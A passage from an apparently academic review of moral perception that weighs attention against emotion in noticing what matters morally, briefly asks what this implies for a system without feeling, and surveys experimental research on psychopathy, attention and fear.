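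In one eye-tracking experiment, participants had to report which side of a screen had more dots. On some trials they earned money for being accurate, and on others for choosing a particular side, whether or not it was right. When they had an incentive to cheat, they looked less at the dots that would have settled the question. This fits the idea that attention affects honesty, but people who had already decided to cheat might also have looked away.

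A 2020 experiment by Yi Yang Teoh and colleagues is better evidence of cause and effect. Participants accepted or rejected proposals to divide money between themselves and an anonymous partner. When they had only a second and a half to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. The order still made a difference in trials where the experimenters chose at random which amount participants saw first, but it made no difference when participants had ten seconds to decide.

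The experiment shows that attention can change a hurried moral choice. It is weaker evidence about someone who has an afternoon to plan an office move. The participants also knew from the start that both amounts mattered, so the experiment does not show how people notice a relevant fact that nobody has pointed out.

In *Seeing Wrongness*, Josefa Toribio argues that the attention described in much of Vance and Werner's evidence depends on memory and background knowledge. A red traffic light, for example, stands out as morally important only to someone who knows what it means. Similarly, when experimenters showed a different face to each eye, participants were conscious for longer of faces that had earlier been described to them as those of thieves or liars. Toribio attributes this to a general tendency to learn and remember negative information.

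Toribio's own answer uses the philosopher Jessie Munton's idea of a "salience structure", the pattern of how easily different pieces of information come to mind. Munton uses it to explain prejudice. If someone meets a Muslim and immediately thinks of terrorism, the fault may lie in how readily that information comes to mind rather than in any particular belief. Toribio suggests that a virtuous person's information is organised better, around moral categories. Such a person, reading that Ana walks with a stick, quickly thinks of stairs and heavy boxes, while another reader may think first of the company's insurance.

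Toribio's account fits the office move better than a theory about perception does, since the printed word "stick" doesn't look like difficulty. It also explains how two people can know the same facts but notice different ones. However, it doesn't explain how anyone acquires a good structure. Emotional experience might make some information so accessible, in which case Toribio has described a result of emotion rather than a substitute for it.

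### How people come to reject their own moral beliefs

James Hutton accepts that attention helps virtuous people notice things, but argues in *What attentional moral perception cannot do but emotions can* (2023) that it cannot explain some changes of mind. His main example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that executions were sometimes justified because they helped society progress. Then he watched one in Paris, and when he saw the head part from the body and heard it fall into the box, he concluded that no theory of progress could justify the act.

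Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, and if a friend had mentioned the sound of the falling head in an argument about progress, it would not have been a good objection. Hutton therefore argues that closer attention to the facts should only have led Tolstoy to apply his old theory to this execution. Instead, Tolstoy gave up the theory. Hutton thinks this happened because Tolstoy felt horror, and in feeling it experienced the execution as wrong. More generally, Hutton considers attention insufficient because non-moral facts do not by themselves imply a moral conclusion.

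Hutton discusses a similar case in *Moral Experience* (2022). Fred is a utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, and he has accepted that this could justify slavery in rare circumstances. He abandons utilitarianism while watching *Roots*, a television drama about slavery. Hutton thinks Fred's moral experience would disappear if he watched without emotion, but would remain if he had the emotions without seeing or hearing anything of slavery. This is some reason to think that emotion matters more than sight, though it depends on what readers find plausible about an imaginary man.

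Attention could still explain some of these conversions. Nicholas Sturgeon suggests that Fred already unconsciously held principles that conflicted with utilitarianism. Hutton thinks it uncharitable to accuse everyone who changes their mind of having contradicted themselves, but people's moral beliefs often conflict, and that is not very shameful. Tolstoy may have believed in progress and also that killing a helpless man is wrong. Watching the execution could have kept the second belief in his mind until it outweighed the first. Hutton's argument is stronger when none of a person's earlier beliefs support the new view, but such cases are hard to identify.

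Emotions can also change people's beliefs for the worse. A man who has been robbed may decide in his rage that thieves deserve torture. Hutton accepts that emotions are fallible, but argues that a person can reliably base beliefs on them if she watches for signs that they are misleading her.

Hutton also argues that emotion explains much of the attention that Vance and Werner describe. Someone who begins to feel insulted by a remark keeps her attention on the speaker, notices his wry smile and realises that he was joking. But Hutton accepts that she must pick out the remark through some kind of monitoring before she feels anything, so emotion does not explain why she first noticed it. In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, he also considers whether emotions alter perception itself, so that people do perceive moral properties after all.

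### Knowing that something is bad and grasping it

Kauppinen writes in *How Emotions Grasp Value* (2024) that he once defended a version of the perceptual theory but has given it up, partly because of Brady's arguments. He now thinks that without emotion, people can know that something is bad but cannot fully grasp its badness. Laura Callahan, Tricia Magalotti and others have defended similar views.

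Kauppinen's example comes from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, an embittered former convict, steals a coin from an orphan boy. He knows at once that this is wrong but does not care. He fully appreciates what he has done only later, when he weeps with guilt and shame. Kauppinen compares this to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white world and knows from books that tomatoes are red. When she first sees a tomato, she learns what redness is like.

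Kauppinen thinks perceiving value requires feeling because values give us reasons to act. If something is dangerous, there is reason to get away from it, so an experience that revealed its danger would have to include a sense that one should get away. Fear includes this sense, along with an unpleasant feeling, even if the frightened person decides to stay. Kauppinen cannot see how an emotionally neutral experience could do the same.

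Kauppinen finds support in the limits of emotion. In one study, people were willing to give more to save a single named child than to save a group of eight. People do not feel eight times as much for eight children, and Kauppinen thinks they also find it hard to grasp how much worse it is for eight to die. He also believes that grasping how bad something is has practical benefits. An official who knows that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity to a million enemy civilians may still talk himself into it, but he would find this harder if he felt how wrong it was.

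The example of the children also shows that grasping value and setting the right priorities don't always go together. An administrator who multiplies correctly will send the money to the eight even if she feels nothing. Kauppinen could reply, perhaps rightly, that she doesn't fully grasp why their lives matter, but she has still noticed what the more emotional donors missed.

### What this implies for a system without feeling

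If attention explains how people notice what matters, a system without feeling could in principle notice it too. Neither Vance and Werner's theory nor Toribio's requires feeling. A system could read "stick" and "boxes", retrieve what it has stored about stairs and falls, and change the schedule. It would need the right salience structure, but it might acquire one from a different source than humans do.

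If perceiving value requires felt evaluation, a system without feeling could not perceive it. The system might react to the remark about Ana, but nothing would seem bad to it. It could still have second-hand knowledge of value, since Milona allows that people learn about value from testimony, as when a boy who likes the idea of drinking several beers accepts his mother's word that he should not. But on the perceptual theory, that knowledge ultimately depends on somebody having felt something. Functional emotions would not help on Kauppinen's view, because he rejects any theory that allows a being with no experience to have full emotions.

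The two sides could therefore agree that the system finds Ana but disagree about how well it would handle new situations. Kauppinen expects people who cannot feel guilt to struggle in such situations because they don't fully understand what makes an act wrong, and the same may be true of machines. If attention is enough, a system without feeling need not do worse than a person whose attention is equally well trained.

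## Failing to notice as a kind of moral failure

Many decent people do not have well-trained attention. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), a chapter based on a 1991 article, Lawrence Blum argues that a person's impartial principles and good deliberation may be "for naught" if she doesn't perceive moral situations as moral ones. He thinks some of the most important moral differences between people are in what they see or miss.

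### Going wrong before reasoning begins

In Blum's subway case, John may have good principles even though he misses the discomfort of the woman with the shopping bags. He may believe that people should give up their seats to anyone who is struggling, and he might stand up at once if Joan nudged him.

Blum gives other cases of this sort. Tim, a white man, is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A taxi drives past them and stops for him. He gets in, relieved, and it does not occur to him that the driver may have passed the woman by because of her race. Theresa is a manager whose employee Julio has a painful leg condition. She accepts that the company has to accommodate him, but she doesn't appreciate how much pain he is in, so she offers him less than he needs.

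John fails to notice discomfort that is in plain view, which is different from ignorance, bad reasoning or weakness of will. He would be merely ignorant if the woman had hidden her discomfort, just as Leo would have been if nobody had written anything about Ana. He would have reasoned badly if he had seen her discomfort and concluded that standing was good for her, and he would have been weak-willed if he had seen that he ought to get up but stayed put because the seat was comfortable. According to *Mistakes We Make*, a person in John's position takes the situation to be morally neutral and so never starts the reasoning that would have revealed an obligation. The essay traces such failures in mature adults either to defects in their principles or concepts, or to lapses in applying them. Tim may lack a concept of discrimination that covers so small an incident, while John probably has the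 concepts he needs and is thinking about something else.

Iris Murdoch's best-known example shows that someone can fail to notice what matters and still behave perfectly. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she describes a mother-in-law, M, who feels that her son has married beneath him. M finds his wife, D, unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, but is always gracious to her and hides her opinion. In time M tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch suggests that readers imagine D has died or moved abroad, so that any change must be in M.

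*Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* (Ratajczyk, 2023) cites Christopher Cordner's observation that M discovers no new details about D. She had noticed D's manner from the beginning, but it had stood out to her only as a fault. A sceptic might say that M has simply become kinder, and that D really is vulgar. Murdoch answers that M is trying to see D justly as well as lovingly. M may still misjudge D, since a doting mother-in-law could mistake real rudeness for high spirits. The best reason to trust M's second look is that she has allowed for a known source of error, her own jealousy.

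### When not noticing deserves blame

Nobody can deliberately overlook something they haven't noticed, so it is puzzling that anyone should deserve blame for overlooking it. Sometimes an earlier choice is to blame. If Leo skims the forty messages because he wants to leave early, he knowingly risks missing something. But John seems to have made no such choice.

Another approach treats what people notice as a sign of what they care about. Angela Smith argued in 2005 that someone who forgets a close friend's birthday can owe an apology even though she never decided to forget, because people tend to remember what matters to them. Jennifer Wright explains in *The Role of Moral Perception in Mature Moral Agency* (2007) that Charles Starkey also holds that perceptions themselves can merit praise or criticism. On his view, Joan's perception is commendable and John's is open to criticism, whatever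 either of them does next.

However, people also overlook things they care about. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school keeps her there for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher holds her responsible even though her lapse doesn't show that she is indifferent to the dog, because she knew everything she needed to know and fell below the standard that applied to her.

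Sher's verdict is plausible when an animal's life is at stake, but it would be harsh if John had been up all night with a sick child. It seems fair to blame people for missing something if they could have noticed it with reasonable effort and missed it through indifference, prejudice or carelessness about something they had a duty to check. This probably applies to Leo if he skims, because his colleagues are relying on his schedule. Tim is harder to judge, partly because we don't know whether he would have noticed the taxi if it had driven past two white businessmen.

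### Whether caring or training prevents it

In *Seeing and Caring*, Margaret Little (1995) argues that caring about people and moral ends plays a "pivotal though contingent role" in making someone reliably aware of morally salient details. For example, a parent at a noisy party may hear her own child crying in another room, although she never decided to listen for it.

Wright raises a version of the circularity objection against the view that emotion enables moral perception. If Joan disapproves of boys kicking an old dog because she perceives that they are being cruel, her disapproval can't be what enables her to perceive the cruelty. The objection is weaker against Little's view, because caring is a lasting disposition, and Joan may have cared about animals for years before she saw the boys.

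Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, gives the main role to training. Kant proposed that people test a "maxim", the principle on which they intend to act, by asking whether they could will that everyone act on it. John's maxim might be to stay in his seat and read the newspaper, which passes easily because it doesn't mention the woman. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), Herman argued that people therefore need some moral knowledge before they can apply Kant's test, and that they acquire it in childhood as "rules of moral salience". These rules pick out features that call for moral attention, such as that somebody is in pain or that a statement would be a lie. They alert a person that she needs to think about what to do, but they don't settle the question. The title of Herman's Tanner Lectures, *Moral Literacy* (1997), suggests a helpful comparison with reading, since fluent readers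 recognise words without consulting spelling rules.

If learned rules are enough to notice what matters, an agent without feeling could in principle have them. Herman was writing about people, though, and children learn such rules from adults they love and fear. Kant thought people should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the sympathy they feel there can help them do what duty requires.

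John's case fits both accounts. He might have noticed the woman if he had cared more about strangers, or if his parents had taught him to look out for heavy bags as well as for elderly passengers. Theresa's case favours Little. She already has the rule that a disability calls for accommodation, but someone who cared about Julio would also ask how the stairs affect his leg. Herman can reply that Theresa's rule is too crude and that a better education would have refined it, although it is unclear how far anyone could refine such rules in advance.

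Tim's case supports Herman's view. A kind man who has never learned how discrimination works may feel warmly towards the woman and her daughter and still see nothing significant in a taxi driving past them. Caring can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In another of Herman's examples, a sympathetic person helps someone, presumably a thief, who is struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night. Sympathy makes the helper notice the burden, but it takes training to notice that the hour and the door matter too.

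M's case is awkward for Little because M's care for her son is part of why she is unfair to his wife, D. Little would need to say that M should have cared about D as well. Sher's dog owner already cared about the dog she forgot, and an alarm on her phone would have helped it more than her affection did.

Little calls the role of caring contingent, so she can accept that an alarm or a rule might sometimes replace it. Her account of noticing therefore doesn't support the strong epistemic reading, which says that no reasoner can reliably find what matters without emotion. But she also claims that a person must have various emotions and motives to understand moral concepts autonomously. If that is right, an agent without feeling could follow Herman's rules but would depend on others to supply them, and perhaps to correct them when they give the wrong result.

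### The Good Samaritan experiment

People in a hurry may not notice someone in need, even if they have good training and the right concerns. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. About half were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road before a Samaritan stops to help. The others were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some that the people next door were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

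Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of those who were late. The topic of the talk seemed to matter less. Of those about to discuss the parable, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several times, a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. But as Anthony Greenwald pointed out in 1975, these results are not good evidence that the parable had no effect. With so few students, a real difference of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

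Darley and Batson tried to separate not noticing from not acting. The man in the doorway scored each student from 0 to 5, and the researchers used a later questionnaire to check the lowest scores. A student scored 0 for failing to notice that the man might need help, 1 for noticing but offering no help, and 2 or more for helping. Darley and Batson do not report how many students got each score, but their averages allow a rough count. The percentages imply that ten students were late and that one of them helped. The ten averaged 0.7, for a total of 7 points. The one who helped scored 2 to 5 points, leaving 2 to 5 for the other nine. Since each of the nine could score only 0 or 1, at least four must have failed to notice that the man might need help, and at least two must have noticed but offered no help.

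Some of the hurried students apparently failed to notice that the man might need help, while others noticed but didn't stop. In interviews afterwards, almost all described him as possibly in need, but often they had not worked this out when they passed him. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had decided not to stop and felt bad about it. These reports are not entirely reliable, because students who had chosen to walk on might have preferred to say they hadn't realised he needed help, and some might have persuaded themselves later that they had known.

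Even the students who chose to walk on were not necessarily weak-willed. Darley and Batson suggest they were torn between the victim, who seemed to need help, and the assistant, who was depending on them to arrive. That makes them less blameworthy than the priest in the parable seems to be.

Some students who did stop made a different mistake. The man told them he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest, but they insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ. They noticed he was in need but paid little attention to what he said he needed. Students with more orthodox religious beliefs were more likely to do this, although no measure of religiosity predicted who would help at all.

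### When emotion causes the failure

Emotion contributed to several of these failures. Jealousy distorted M's view of D, and Blum thinks Tim's relief at getting a taxi may have kept him from fully registering whom it had passed. Critics of emotion argue that sympathy can similarly mislead people by drawing them to one sufferer at the expense of many others.

The standard evidence for this is the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to a particular person than to people known only through statistics. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people gave more towards a house for a poor family if the charity had already selected the family than if it had yet to choose one, even though they weren't told which family it was.

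In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people five dollars each to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17. Among people who first read a short lesson about this effect, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26, so the lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia. In a later experiment, people gave Rokia about half as much after doing arithmetic problems as after describing their feelings about words such as "baby".

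Small and colleagues attribute the effect to sympathy, but their evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. But feelings did predict donations better among people who read about Rokia without the lesson.

The identifiable victim effect now looks doubtful. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the research and found no support for the effect. It estimated that the type of victim explained none of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) ran a related test with 2,003 Americans and didn't find the effect either. An earlier analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 results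 and found a correlation of only 0.05. Individual appeals such as the one for "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000, may still succeed for reasons that a short experiment doesn't capture, including days of live television coverage.

Insensitivity to numbers is a separate problem. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people imagine one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and name a sum that matches how they feel about it. Richard Carson replied in 1997 that most surveys that varied the size of a benefit found that people would pay more for a larger one. But the increase may still be far too small. Small and colleagues also cite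 evidence that people respond more to proportions than to totals, so that ten deaths cause more concern in a community of 200 than in a country of many millions.

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels, to a spotlight that lights up one spot and leaves everything else dark. One of his main examples is a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a fatally ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who needed it more. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

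This is stronger evidence than the donations to Rokia, because helping Sheri directly harmed other children. But it counts against only one kind of emotional response. Bloom recommends compassion, a warm concern for people that doesn't involve sharing their feelings, and compassion is also an emotion on most definitions. Defenders of empathy, such as the psychologist Jamil Zaki, add that people can choose where to direct it. The participants could have imagined how the other children felt, but they would first have had to think of those children, and their feelings for Sheri made this less likely.

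Cool deliberation can also fail. Small and colleagues found that it reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to anyone else. They expect it to work better where people feel little sympathy to begin with, and cite an experiment on subsidising drugs for people with AIDS. Participants distracted by a second task gave less support to patients they blamed for their illness than to other patients. Without the distraction, liberals supported both groups equally, but conservatives did not.

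### Whether emotion can be the standard

Emotion is a fairly good guide to a single person in visible distress nearby, but a poor one to large numbers, to people out of sight, and to wrongs that benefit the person who ought to notice them. These errors are too regular for what people's emotions actually make salient to be the standard of what deserves attention. Bloom's claim that Sheri's supporters overlooked the other children relies on those children's needs, which don't depend on how strongly anyone felt about them. A machine that weighted every feature exactly as people's emotions do would make the same mistakes.

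Defenders of the constitutive reading can accept this, because they define moral salience by which emotions are fitting, not by which ones people happen to feel. They can say that concern for 200,000 birds ought to be greater than concern for 2,000, even if nobody feels the difference. But in such cases the number of birds makes the greater concern fitting, and people can find out the number by counting.

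Counting can't fully replace emotion, since someone who had never cared about birds might see no reason to count them. Emotion may be what first leads people to treat suffering as important, while arithmetic and rules help them find the suffering they haven't noticed. If Leo stops at the line about Ana because it touches him, he can then check the staff list for anyone else who shouldn't be lifting boxes. He may find a new colleague with a bad back whom nobody has mentioned.

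## What psychopathy shows about feeling and attention

If emotion is what first leads people to treat suffering as important, people with less emotion should be worse at noticing it. Psychopathy looks like a natural test, because people with this personality disorder seem to reason normally but feel little guilt, fear or sympathy. Jack Henry Abbott, an American convict and diagnosed psychopath, wrote that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Researchers who pooled the available studies found a correlation of only −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, so psychopaths are not noticeably less intelligent than other people.

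Damasio's brain-injured patients had mostly grown up with ordinary emotions, so they may have kept concerns they had learned through emotion. Psychopathic traits usually appear in childhood, and a psychopath may never have acquired those concerns.

### How psychologists measure it

In prisons, psychologists mostly assess psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores 20 traits as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The traits include superficial charm, pathological lying, impulsivity and a varied criminal record. Researchers in North America usually call someone a psychopath if he scores at least 30 out of 40. About 1 per cent of the general population are psychopaths, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of men in prison.

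Only four of the traits directly concern weak moral emotion: lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Together they are worth eight points, so a man could in principle score 32 without showing any of them. For this reason, researchers often analyse the emotional and interpersonal traits separately from the impulsive and antisocial ones.

### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

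James Blair offered the best-known emotional explanation of psychopathy in 1995. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, as a dog does by baring its throat. Blair proposed that people have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which responds to signs of distress such as crying. When a small boy hits his sister and sees her cry, the mechanism gives him an unpleasant urge to stop. After this happens many times, just the thought of hitting her makes him feel bad. He comes to see hitting as wrong because it hurts her, and not only because his parents forbid it. If the mechanism is weak, he learns that hitting is forbidden but never comes to feel bad at the thought of it.

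Blair tested this with a task from developmental psychology. The experimenter describes an act such as hitting another child or talking in class, and asks whether it is wrong, why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually say that talking would then be fine but hitting would not. They distinguish moral rules, which protect people, from conventional rules, which depend on an authority.

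Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other men in secure hospitals. The other men distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but the psychopaths generally did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, recounts that when Blair asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some psychopaths answered that it isn't socially acceptable.

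However, psychopaths tended to say that hitting and talking in class would both be wrong even if a teacher allowed them. Blair had predicted the opposite, that they would treat both as things a teacher could permit. He suspected that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of release. Nerantzi writes that for psychopaths all transgressions are conventional, which fits the reasons some of them gave but not their answers about permission.

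In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the test in which condemning everything would not help. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half were acts people consider wrong even when no rule forbids them, and asked them to pick out that half. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though some components of psychopathy predicted performance, as did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled studies of 4,376 people and found only a small relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement.

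One response is that the psychopaths' correct answers are not real moral judgements. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, argues that many of these answers are strategic statements about what other people accept, and that a psychopath's own judgement shows mainly in how he typically behaves. A man trying to impress a parole board could plausibly answer this way. But behaviour is generally a poor test of judgement. The seminary students who felt bad about hurrying past the man in the doorway apparently judged that he needed help, although they didn't stop.

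Larsen, a philosopher who studies psychopathy, thinks many theorists wrongly assume that psychopaths have no emotions at all. If their emotions are only weaker than other people's, we should expect their moral judgements to differ somewhat, not to be absent. The small effect that Marshall and colleagues found is consistent with this.

These results count against the idea that people need normal emotions to tell right from wrong when asked. We can learn much less from them about noticing, because somebody else had already picked out what to consider, as with the problems Damasio's patients solved in the laboratory.

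### Newman's attentional account

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that psychopaths can respond to emotional information but often fail to attend to it. According to his response modulation hypothesis, they have difficulty shifting attention to anything that should make them reconsider while they are pursuing a goal. This resembles a fault in the interrupt systems that Simon and Sloman described. A psychopath busy with the office schedule would be like a program whose filter blocks almost every interruption while it works.

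In an early experiment, Newman and colleagues had prisoners play a card game in which they won nearly every hand at first and then lost more and more often. Psychopaths kept playing too long. When the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card and look at the result, the psychopaths stopped at about the same point as the others. They could evidently take their losses into account if something made them pause.

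A more direct test measures how hard people blink at a sudden loud noise, because they blink harder if they are already afraid. The extra strength of the blink, called fear-potentiated startle, lets researchers measure fear without relying on what participants say about themselves, which is useful with people who may lie.

In 2010 Newman and colleagues used this measure with 125 prisoners, who watched coloured letters on a screen. The colour showed whether an electric shock might follow, and from time to time there was a burst of noise. The prisoners did three tasks. In the first, they responded to the colour, so they had to attend to the sign of danger. In the second, they reported whether the letter was a capital. In the third, they said from memory whether each letter matched the one two places earlier. The colour was visible throughout, but they needed it only for the first task.

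The prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed as much fear as anyone else when they were attending to the colour, but less when they were attending to something else. The difference was about the same in the easy and hard tasks, and it remained when the researchers measured psychopathy using only its emotional and interpersonal traits. If psychopaths could not feel fear, they should have shown less of it in all three tasks.

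*Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011), by Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, narrowed down when the deficit occurs. The researchers tested 87 new prisoners. This time a coloured box, separate from the letter, signalled the possible shock, and one appeared a fifth of a second before the other. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed the deficit only when they had to attend to the letter and it came first. When the box came first, they showed normal fear, even though the box was irrelevant to their task. The researchers therefore proposed an early "bottleneck", in which attention already fixed on a goal keeps out whatever arrives next.

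In 2013 Christine Larson and colleagues repeated this experiment in a mobile brain scanner at a prison, with 24 psychopaths and 25 other prisoners. When the letter came first and was the focus of the task, the psychopaths' right amygdala responded less to the threat than the other prisoners' did. The researchers found no difference in the other three conditions. The psychopaths also had more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people concentrate, and this statistically accounted for their weaker amygdala response.

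Larson and colleagues took this to mean that intense concentration suppresses the emotional response. But a correlation between two brain regions does not show which influences the other. The amygdala helps direct attention, so a weak emotional response could leave a psychopath's concentration undisturbed. In several conditions, even the other prisoners' amygdalas did not reliably respond more to threat than to safety, which makes the measure less convincing. All the participants were white men, although Newman's group has reported a broadly similar effect of attention in women prisoners.

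The threat in these experiments was to the participant himself. Someone who overlooks a sign that he may get a shock might still notice another person's pain, or the reverse.

### Attention to other people

In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues reported that boys with psychopathic traits were worse than others at recognising fear in photographs of faces, but that the problem disappeared when they were told to look at the eyes. In a later eye-tracking experiment, boys with these traits looked at the eyes less often and for less time when nobody told them where to look. Wide eyes are the clearest sign of fear in a face, so a child who doesn't look at them will often miss the fear.

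The instruction helped the boys name an emotion, but that doesn't mean they were moved by it, and the benefit was temporary. Patrick Sylvers and colleagues found evidence that the difficulty begins even earlier. They showed children faces that other images initially kept out of awareness, and children with more psychopathic traits took longer to become aware of the frightened faces. Sylvers told PsyPost that training children to attend to faces therefore won't solve the underlying problem. That may be too pessimistic, since Dadds's instruction did improve recognition, but the finding suggests that telling children to pay attention is not a complete remedy.

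Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether psychopaths can share other people's feelings if they try. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men who were watching short films of one person's hand stroking, hurting or pushing away another's. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands to find which brain regions responded to such experiences. At first, the men simply watched the films, and these regions were less active in the psychopaths than in the others. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the films, the difference became much smaller.

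Activity in these regions is only indirect evidence of feeling, and the difference did not vanish. Still, psychopaths seem to have more capacity for empathy than they ordinarily use. The ordinary use matters more for moral salience than the capacity does, because nobody tells Leo to empathize with Ana before he reads the message about parking, and anyone who did would already have noticed her for him.

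The emotional and attentional accounts are therefore less opposed than they appear. A psychopath may miss Ana's difficulty because his attention stays on the schedule, but his attention may stay there because her difficulty doesn't matter to him. *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* also explains that both accounts predict a weak early response that a long or intense enough stimulus can overcome. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to change what psychopaths care about without changing where they look.

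### How robust the deficits are

In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) combined data from 94 samples, totalling 7,340 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and difficulty in adjusting behaviour was 0.20, so psychopathy accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance. The difficulty appeared in emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones, which supports Newman's hypothesis, since a purely emotional deficit should not affect neutral tasks. But Smith and Lilienfeld also found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, and they concluded that the hypothesis is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole.

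Newman and Baskin-Sommers replied that Smith and Lilienfeld had misunderstood the hypothesis, confused earlier versions of it with later ones, and treated particular tasks as though they were the theory. They also accused Smith and Lilienfeld of favouring the rival view that psychopaths lack fear. The objection about tasks was reasonable, because many older experiments did not control where participants directed their attention. However, interpreting the theory correctly would not make up for negative results that were never published.

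In a 2016 review, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil found that psychopaths have trouble detecting threats and responding to them automatically, but found little evidence that they feel less fear, according to Medical Xpress' *Psychopaths feel fear but see no danger* (2016). The review separated the detection of threats from the conscious experience of fear. Its findings cast doubt on the traditional view that psychopaths are fearless. Hervey Cleckley, whose *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought the typical psychopath "incapable of anxiety", according to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*

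If that is right, being able to feel an emotion is not enough to make someone notice what it responds to. But these people do have feelings, so their case doesn't show that noticing can happen without any. The evidence about experience is also thin, because researchers have to rely on participants' reports. Research on empathy has the same problem. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* notes that the most common empathy tests are self-reports.

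Experiments on learned fear have produced conflicting results. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, prisoners with very high checklist scores sweated less at a signal that something unpleasant was coming, and the emotional traits best predicted this. But *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports larger amygdala responses in psychopaths than in other people. In that experiment, psychopaths with little anxiety, usually classed as "primary", learned the fear response well, while more anxious psychopaths did not. This counts against Cleckley's view, which implies that the calmest psychopaths should have the greatest deficit.

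More recent findings are also hard to reconcile. Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, found that unpleasant pictures strengthened the startle blink less in ordinary people with more psychopathic traits. A 2024 comparison of 21 psychopathic offenders with 43 others, *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, found no particular difficulty with frightened faces. The 2025 experiments in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* suggest that some people with psychopathic traits enjoy frightening things. They may detect the danger without difficulty but appraise it as exciting.

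Reviews have made the brain evidence look more consistent than it is. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and colleagues examined 38 studies of brain structure in psychopaths and 45 publications that reviewed such research. In the original studies, 64 per cent of the comparisons found no significant effect, but only 9 per cent of the results cited in the reviews were null. The original studies contained 13 results for the amygdala, of which six were null and four were reductions in volume. The reviews mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, and only three of those mentions were of null results.

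Jalava and colleagues' analysis undermines the common claim that psychopaths have a well-established abnormality of the amygdala. It doesn't directly undermine Larson's experiment on brain activity, because it looked only at brain structure. Larsen, who collaborated on the analysis, argues more broadly in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) that psychopaths are not meaningfully more dangerous than other criminals or psychologically different from them, and that courts should stop using psychopathy assessments. In an excerpt from the book, *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, he warns that brain scans can lend scientific authority to these assessments.

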